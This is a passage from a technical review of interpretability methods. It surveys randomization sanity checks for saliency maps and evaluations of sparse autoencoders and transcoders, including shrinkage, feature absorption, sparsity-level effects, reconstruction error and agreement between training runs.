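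Reversing the signs of the filter makes every pair active except the one at the edge. The gradient is then −1 and 2 beside the edge and 1 elsewhere, except at the ends of the row. Both maps mark the edge, even though the filters are opposites and neither was trained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

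This offers another way to interpret Bansal and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation made the maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks more alike. Some of that similarity may have come from giving both networks the same image, rather than from anything the networks had in common.

### Integrated gradients and the sign of a score

The results for integrated gradients depend on whether the experimenter keeps the signs of the scores. This method compares the input x with a baseline x′, usually a black image, and gives pixel i the score

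(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). A positive score means the pixel raised the output compared with the baseline, and a negative score means the pixel lowered it.

After cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the map of a bird photo. The rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomization also stayed high, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

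Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already explained much of this pattern in *A Note about* (2018). They were replying to an earlier paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for all of them, so integrated gradients gives them a score of zero whatever the network computes.

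These zeros inflate the correlation between absolute scores because they tie for last place in both maps. If a share p of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation in a large image is

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

The expected correlation is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Two maps that share only a black background would score as almost identical. If the scores keep their signs, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking, with unrelated positive and negative scores on either side, and the expected correlation is 0.

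With the black pixels excluded, the correlation between absolute scores fell sharply when the output layer was randomized, but still leveled off at around 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly got nearly the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying the image by each of two unrelated random vectors and comparing the results. The remaining similarity therefore came from pixel brightness, which is a factor in both maps.

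The signed scores of integrated gradients pass the test, but a picture that shows only their magnitudes can still mislead viewers. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the earlier experiments did not show the method to be untrustworthy. The test is also easy to pass when signs are kept, because multiplying the image by new random numbers each time would also pass.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ by leaving it out. For Inception, this cut the SSIM between the original and randomized maps by almost half. In a language model that classified movie reviews, the explanations changed under randomization with or without the factor, probably because a word's score is a sum over many dimensions and the patterns the factor introduces cancel out.

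They also tracked max-sensitivity and infidelity as they randomized Inception. Without the factor, and averaged over ten images, max-sensitivity was 0.26 for the trained network and 0.30 once every layer was random. From these scores alone, a reader could hardly tell which network had been trained. Infidelity rose from 0.0001 to about 3,500, although part of the increase may come from a change in the scale of the network's outputs, since infidelity grows with their square. In the language model, neither measure changed much.

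### How the task affects the result

In MNIST the digit is the only object in the image, so a good map for a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can therefore fail the randomization test because of the task. ImageNet photos, which mostly show one centered object, may have the same problem.

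They designed tasks on which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to say whether a digit was complete. In another, they put two ImageNet photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but covered both photos for a random one. Plain gradients gave the same result.

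These experiments show that guided backpropagation maps can depend on a network's weights. The evidence is example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, but the differences are large. The result is less reassuring for someone who has trained a network on an ordinary task, where a broken network's map may still look as good as a working network's.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to be useful. If both methods pass on well-designed tasks, the test gives no reason to prefer either. They suggest comparing methods on artificial tasks where researchers know which part of the image matters.

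### Noise and unchanged layers

A tool that returned fresh random noise every time would get an excellent score on the randomization test, because its maps would always change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, derive this from the formula for SSIM, which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 score 0.50, while unrelated maps score 0.005. The test therefore favors noisy methods, and gradients of ReLU networks are often noisy.

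A faithful map can stay partly the same after randomization. Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights in the early steps. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should give the grass a score of zero both before and after randomization.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

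Randomizing a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should remain similar too.

These arguments apply to partly randomized networks, so they do not explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments even when no learned weights remained.

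Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients on a faithfulness test. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image one by one and measured how much the network's confidence fell. A method can do well on this test and still fail under randomization, because a map that traces the main object will often cover the regions that a network relies on, even if the map hardly depends on the weights. Such a map would probably do worse for a network that relied on something unexpected, such as a watermark, which is when a user most needs the map.

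Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect on an explanation. Among methods that pass, a larger change does not indicate a better explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers test probes similarly, by training them on randomly assigned labels. With SAEs, they can randomize either the model that supplies the activations or part of the SAE.

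In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the randomized models kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and others had random embeddings too.

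They then scored 100 latents from each SAE for interpretability. A language model was given only a description of each latent and had to judge whether the tokens marked in various texts activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Explained variance was also broadly similar.

Latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. For example, one latent responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions.

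A random transformer can support such latents because each token always enters it as the same vector, even if that vector is random. Later layers may transform the vector but still preserve information about which token it came from. Consistent with this account, when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token in a control experiment, the interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

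A latent for the token "Stark" may therefore be a faithful explanation of a random transformer. Unlike in the failure of guided backpropagation, where the explanation itself stayed the same, the explanations here changed and only their average scores stayed similar. The experiment shows that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. It does not show that SAEs trained on real models have failed to find such things, and Heap and colleagues say so.

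The overlap also depends on the model and the data. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than random versions of the large ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, in which interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Chess may differ because useful concepts such as a knight fork do not correspond to single tokens that an untrained model would pass along.

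### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- A Frozen Decoder SAE has random latent directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active.
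- A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE also starts with random directions. Training can move them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- A Frozen Encoder SAE has random encoder weights, so chance largely determines what activates each latent. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They tested the SAEs on several standard measures. For sparse probing, they picked the one latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and used it to classify new texts. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they tried to change one fact in the model while preserving others. An edit might replace some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

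In the headline results, the baselines scored close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The table gives the detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on the middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input.

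| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline scores come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder does best on probing but poorly on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder does well on editing but falls behind on probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, so the baselines are better described as surprisingly close to it than as equal to it. Across three model layers, two types of SAE and all the baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

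The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, the best match for a given feature among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the Soft-Frozen Decoder has practically no chance of containing the exact direction of a given feature, but its latents can still learn to point partly toward features.

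Their own further tests suggest that this freedom matters for editing. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Freezing the directions completely, with the same kind of random start, lowered it to 0.56. Probing scores, in contrast, stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 at all three settings.

Probing may be the weaker test here. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance, and probing uses the one that tracks it best. The Frozen Decoder's encoder is also trained, and probing uses only the latent activations that the encoder produces. Probing scores can therefore be good even when the latent directions are meaningless.

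In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, the editing results provide little evidence about either kind of SAE. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. The editing score averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for preserving the other facts. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall. If no SAE scores much above 0.5, similar scores show only that none of them edits well.

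If an SAE with random directions scores 0.69 on probing, another SAE's score of 0.72 is not good evidence that its directions are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that researchers train the baselines alongside any new SAE and report the gap between their scores on each measure. A large gap would be some evidence that training the part frozen in the baseline mattered, but not that the model uses the latents.

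### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where they could compare the latents with the true features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had as many latents as there were true features, and its target for the number active at once also matched the data. They compared four architectures: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka (which learns a hierarchy of latents).

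When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This helps explain how reconstruction could be good when recovery was poor, because with the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations.

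Unlike the frozen baselines, this test directly measures whether an SAE has found the right features. It shows that SAEs with the same explained variance can differ greatly in how much they recover. It does not show what share of a language model's features an SAE finds, since the synthetic features are independent and those in language probably are not. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 100 latents active, its average best cosine similarity with the true features was 0.83, while the others scored between 0.38 and 0.50 even though each had an explained variance of at least 0.84.

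TopK may therefore be a better choice for real models too, but Korznikov and colleagues doubt it, because on Gemma, frozen versions of the TopK SAE scored nearly as well as the trained one. They conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup. That doesn't follow, because they compared the SAEs using the same standard measures that they say cannot show whether an SAE has found the right features.

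## What a sparsity penalty removes from a model's computation

An SAE usually has far more latents than an activation has dimensions, so it could reconstruct every activation perfectly in infinitely many ways. The sparsity penalty favors solutions with little latent activity, which researchers hope will match the model's own features. But the penalty distorts the reconstructed activations and can merge features that the model keeps separate, and reconstruction error measures only part of this.

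### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature has strength x in an activation, and one latent with a direction of length 1 represents it with activation z. The part of the SAE's loss that depends on z is

(x − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0.

With a sparsity penalty λz, the loss for a feature of strength x and activation z ≥ 0 is (x − z)² + λz. Its derivative with respect to z, −2(x − z) + λ, is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, the best allowed activation is 0. With λ = 0.5, a feature of strength 2 gets an activation of 1.75, and a feature of strength 0.2 gets an activation of 0. Every run with the same λ has this bias, so it would not show up as disagreement between runs.

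Google DeepMind (2024) described the underlying difficulty as a conflict between two jobs, detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. Newer SAEs separate the two:

- Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their strength. The penalty applies only to the first part.
- JumpReLU SAEs leave activations above their learned threshold unchanged. Their penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their sizes.
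- TopK SAEs have no penalty, so the activations they keep stay at full strength.

These designs remove most of the shrinkage, but weak features can still vanish. With a penalty that counts latents, keeping a feature adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds x², so keeping it lowers the loss only if x² is greater than λ. With λ = 0.5, a value of 2 stays at 2 and a value of 0.2 vanishes as before. A value of 0.5 now vanishes too, whereas the older penalty would have kept it at 0.25. In a TopK SAE, a value of 0.2 survives if fewer than k others are larger, so whether it is kept depends on the other features in the activation.

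*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, were still about 10% shorter than the original activations. This may be due to omission rather than shrinkage, since a reconstruction that omits a component perpendicular to the rest is also shorter. Omitting 19% of the squared length in this way makes the reconstruction 10% shorter.

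### Absorption

Let p and c be two perpendicular features of length 1, and suppose that c never occurs without p. An SAE can rebuild the input p + c in two ways. Separate latents for p and c each have an activation of 1, so the older penalty is 2 (taking λ = 1). A single merged latent with direction (p + c)/√2 has an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both rebuild the input exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which favors the merged latent.

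The SAE still needs a latent for p, because p also occurs alone, but that latent now has to stay off whenever c is present. A penalty on the number of active latents favors merging even more, because merging reduces that number from 2 to 1. The remedies for shrinkage therefore do not help here.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. In their main example, p is "starts with S" and c is the word "short". They also proved that partial merging pays. If the latent for c takes over a share δ of p, its direction becomes c + δp, and the latent for p only has to supply the remaining 1 − δ. Reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the total activation is 2 − δ. This proof lets the merged direction grow longer than 1, which is why the cost falls all the way to 1. If the SAE keeps every direction at length 1, as many do, the total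 is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which still falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared, but the other two features were unaffected. Less tidy data gave partial absorption. For example, when the strength of p varied, the latent for p activated at about 0.2 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both features.

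The researchers found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S but stays off for "short", which the model can spell. A second latent is active on variants of "short". Its direction is about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for "starts with S" as the first latent's, but it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the second latent badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from that latent's direction, switching it off had little effect.

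The first latent's label, "starts with S", is wrong for "short", and a user could not tell this from its list of top examples. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters most for someone who wants a latent to catch every case of something, such as deceptive behavior. The second latent can arguably be described accurately as "short, which starts with S".

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, and Google used a version of this training for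 its second Gemma Scope collection.

### When the sparsity level is wrong

Absorption occurs only when one feature always, or nearly always, appears alongside another. If the SAE has too few active latents, much weaker correlations are enough to mix features. Users set L0, the average number of latents active on an input, directly in a TopK SAE and through λ in most others. Researchers commonly treat it as a free choice and prefer whichever SAE has the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0.

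That comparison can favor the wrong dictionary. Suppose p and c are rare, half of the inputs that contain c also contain p, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. A pure latent for c reconstructs c perfectly but misses p, so its squared error is 0 when c appears alone and 1 when both are present, or 0.5 on average. Tilting the latent's direction 32° toward p makes it a worse description of c, but changes the errors to 0.28 and 0.11 and lowers the average to 0.19.

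Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that when an SAE's L0, the average number of features it uses per input, is too low, it can reconstruct its input better with incorrect features than with the true ones. They used 50 correlated features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution.

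Latents also mix features that tend not to occur together, but with opposite signs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but in their experiments it left many latents correct, whereas an L0 that was too low affected every latent. Starting training with too few active latents and increasing to 11 did not fully recover the features, whereas starting with too many and decreasing to 11 did recover them.

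Nobody knows the true L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average cosine similarity between an SAE's latents, which is higher when the latents contain parts of the same features. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of over 100 probing tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide to some of its newer SAEs, recommends 30 to 60 for most tasks.

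The figure of 200 is uncertain. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the curve mainly to rule out values that are clearly wrong. Good probing scores are weak support for the figure, because SAEs with frozen random directions also did well on probing. In the absorption study, the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, although Chanin and colleagues warned against treating this as an optimum. There may also be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to get cleaner while others became more mixed.

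### How much reconstruction errors disturb predictions

Real SAEs also fail to rebuild part of each activation. In 2024, Gurnee tested how much this error changes the next-token predictions of GPT-2, a small language model, by replacing activations with their reconstructions from public SAEs. Gurnee measured the change using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For comparison, Gurnee replaced the same activations with random points that were as far from the original activations as the reconstructions were.

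The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee altered the activation of only one token, so the accumulation of errors over a text was not the only cause. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that reducing reconstruction error might not make SAEs more faithful.

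The result depends on what counts as a random error. Activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a step in a random direction does not reflect this. To account for this, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and took steps along the difference between the two. These steps disturbed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same size. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers. Using the difference between two real activations gave similar results.

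Lee and Heimersheim concluded that SAE errors are not unusually harmful, contrary to Gurnee's stronger claim. The practical warning still applies, because errors of equal size can have very different effects. Suppose the next layer computes 10h₁ + 0.1h₂. An error of 0.5 in h₁ changes the result by 5, while the same error in h₂ changes it by 0.05, though both add 0.25 to the squared reconstruction error.

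*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* later tested whether realistic activations can be built from latents. The artificial activations affected the model much as real ones do once the researchers controlled for how many latents they combined and how similar the latents' directions were. An arbitrary combination of latents is therefore a poor model of a real activation.

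### What the errors contain

Engels and colleagues studied the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, which they call dark matter. For SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from activations to the SAE's errors and tested it on new activations. In their summary, they report that the activation linearly predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. In the detailed results, the figures range from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length, depending on the SAE.

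The error is linearly predictable from the activation h, so it is not just random noise. A feature missing from the dictionary could explain this. If the SAE has no latent for a feature with direction u, its error includes (u·h)u, which is a linear function of h. Uniform shrinkage is at most part of the explanation. It would also make the error predictable, since a reconstruction of 0.9h leaves an error of 0.1h, but the predicted error would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with h, and Engels and colleagues found about 0.5.

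The part of an SAE's error that a linear map cannot predict is a stronger reason to doubt that larger SAEs will eventually capture everything. In the middle layers, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part about the same size. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part does not consist of features the SAE has yet to learn. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so they support the suspicion only weakly. The nonlinear part does affect the model's predictions, since it contributed to the rise in prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

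Part of the problem may be that some of what an activation contains doesn't suit a sparse dictionary. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small channel without a sparsity penalty to the SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a similar method, which removes the one direction in which activations vary most, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the removed part back before the model continues. Reconstruction error on the remaining content fell in every model tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%, and separately trained SAEs shared more of their top latents.

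### Error terms and end-to-end training

Researchers who trace circuits with SAEs often keep the reconstruction error instead of trying to eliminate it, a method introduced by Marks and colleagues. The researchers add the error e = h − ĥ to the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, which restores the original activation h and leaves the model's output unchanged. They can then switch off one latent while holding e fixed, and attribute any change in the output to that latent. In the circuit graph, e appears as an extra node beside the latents.

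The error node shows how much of a computation the latents leave out, but not what that part does. Engels and colleagues describe such nodes as large noise terms that complicate circuits. They could predict at most about 10% of the error from SAEs on earlier parts of the model. An error node also doesn't reveal absorption. In the p + c example, the merged latent rebuilds the input exactly, so e is 0.

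End-to-end training changes the goal of the SAE instead. It minimizes

KL(predictions from h, predictions from ĥ) + sparsity penalty,

so an error counts according to its effect on the model's output. In the example of 10h₁ + 0.1h₂, the SAE would learn to rebuild h₁ accurately and could neglect h₂. The risk is that the later layers may arrive at the right output from ĥ by a different route than the one they take from h. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes changes to the activations in later layers.

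Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end training finds directions that affect the model's predictions more. They pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of latents that were not active in the text and measured how much the predictions changed. The end-to-end latents had no more effect than ordinary ones, and those from the end-to-end version without the extra penalty had the least. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly, including over directions in which activations rarely vary. The comparison may be unfair because it used SAEs with an L0 of about 30, and end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

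A large effect is an ambiguous sign of quality. In the same experiments, latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, these SAEs are also the most likely to mix several features into one latent, and pushing several features at once may well change the output more.

### How much performance survives

The usual score for preserved performance compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions:

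(loss with the activation removed − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the activation removed − original loss).

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction did not increase the loss. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page for one Gemma Scope SAE, lists a loss of 12.44 with the activation removed, 3.05 with the SAE and 2.94 for the original model, which gives a score of 0.99. Even with a score this close to 1, the SAE raises the loss by 0.11, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 10%. Removing an activation raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction gets a high score.

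*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) reports some of the best preservation among that year's results. Its SAEs explain more than 99.7% of the variance in two layers of a model that predicts the course of patients' diseases. When the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model's top prediction stayed the same 98.6% of the time for one layer and 98.1% for the other. These figures are weak evidence about large language models because this model has only 2.23 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,133 tokens. The test also included routine entries such as dates of birth, which may be easier to preserve than diagnoses.

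*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that, on GPT-2, a new type of SAE that varies the number of active latents with the input lowers reconstruction error and damage to predictions. It interprets this as evidence that the SAE separates mixed features into interpretable concepts. That doesn't follow, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results show that a dictionary of mixed features can have lower error than one that separates them.

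Better reconstruction does not always preserve more of a model's performance, either. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, compares SAEs for two language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. At all six values of k, the larger model's SAE explained more of the variance but recovered less of the loss. With k = 8, explained variance was 0.154 higher and the share of loss recovered was 0.106 lower. With k = 256, the differences were 0.017 and 0.037. The post suggests that a very sparse SAE uses its few latents for the directions with the most variance and misses others that matter more for prediction. Each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, so longer training might narrow the gap.

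### The same output by a different mechanism

An SAE or a similar tool could preserve a model's outputs perfectly without describing how the model produces them. This matters most for transcoders, which replace part of the model's computation. Researchers like transcoders because the direct connections between their latents are linear once attention is held fixed, which makes circuits easier to trace, as *Gemma Scope 2* explains.

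Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, constructed a case where a transcoder goes wrong. The model outputs the absolute value of each entry of its input, which takes two ReLUs per entry:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The transcoder found almost exactly these pieces when trained on random sparse inputs. Olah then made one input, r = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent that activates on r and outputs all of r at once, although the model does nothing special with r. As with absorption, this latent lowers the sparsity penalty. Three separate latents would add 3 to the simple penalty, while one latent with a direction of length 1 adds √3, or about 1.73. Olah's penalty was closer to counting latents, which makes the reduction larger.

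The two mechanisms give the same output on r but respond differently when the input changes. Suppose the memorizing latent outputs r · ReLU(r·x − 2), which equals r when x = r. Raising the first entry of the input from 1 to 1.1 should raise only the first output. The latent instead raises the first three outputs to 1.1, because a single activation scales all three.

As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the table of slopes that shows how much each input entry affects each output entry. In the toy model, this eliminated the memorizing latent but slightly distorted some of the others. Olah does not expect an exact match to be ideal for real models, where each neuron may serve several features and the Jacobian includes side effects of this sharing. Olah describes all of the note's results as very preliminary.

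*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a newer tool, whose latents read from one layer and can write to all later ones. The test model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, first the XORs and then the AND. XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's outputs with latents that compute the final answer directly from the inputs, so its circuit has one step instead of two. The sparsity penalty encourages this because a latent already active in the first layer can also write to the second while adding little to the penalty, whereas activating another latent in the second layer adds more. Evidence that the same thing happens in real language models is indirect, since nobody knows their true circuits.

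### Interpretability as a guide to steering

Many users judge an SAE by how easy its latents are to interpret. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* whether interpretability predicts how well the latents can steer a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability with the same kind of description test as Heap and colleagues. To steer a model, they added a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations while it generated text. A language model then rated whether the text showed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

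The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and slightly negative for L0s of about 520 and 820. With just 15 SAEs at each level, only the result for an L0 of about 50 is clearly distinguishable from chance.

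Wang and colleagues then chose latents for steering by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the latents chosen this way, steering scores no longer correlated with interpretability. Successful steering does not prove that a latent is faithful, since pushing strongly in some direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction on its own. But the result means that anyone who wants to control a model should pick latents by their measured effect on its outputs rather than by how clear their descriptions are.

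## Whether agreement between training runs shows that features are real

When researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against a model's true features, they often compare them with the latents from a second training run. Latents often do not reappear in the second run. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Pythia 160M that differed only in their seed shared 42% of their latents.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, and on average about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight comparisons. Some latents must therefore recur in almost every run, while others almost never recur.

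A latent that appears in only one run can still have a clear meaning. One such latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. Given only the first latent's description, a language model could pick out the texts that activate it with 86.5% accuracy. However, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

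### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

In an ordinary SAE, training can turn a latent toward any direction at all. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed to make runs agree by limiting this freedom. They first run k-means, an algorithm that sorts activations into clusters and returns the center of each. Every latent must then point along a weighted average of these centers:

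D = WC.

Here each row of C is a cluster center, each row of D is the direction of one latent, and each row of W holds nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version also allows each latent a small deviation. On the image network DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched latents from different runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for TopK SAEs, with almost the same explained variance (0.893 and 0.895).

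Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this agreement to the initialization. W starts as the identity matrix, which places each latent exactly on one cluster center. Every run uses the same centers, so all runs start with the same dictionary. Such a tool is stable by construction, meaning its runs agree because they share a fixed part, regardless of what the model contains. The Frozen Decoder SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would agree perfectly for the same reason if every run used the same random directions.

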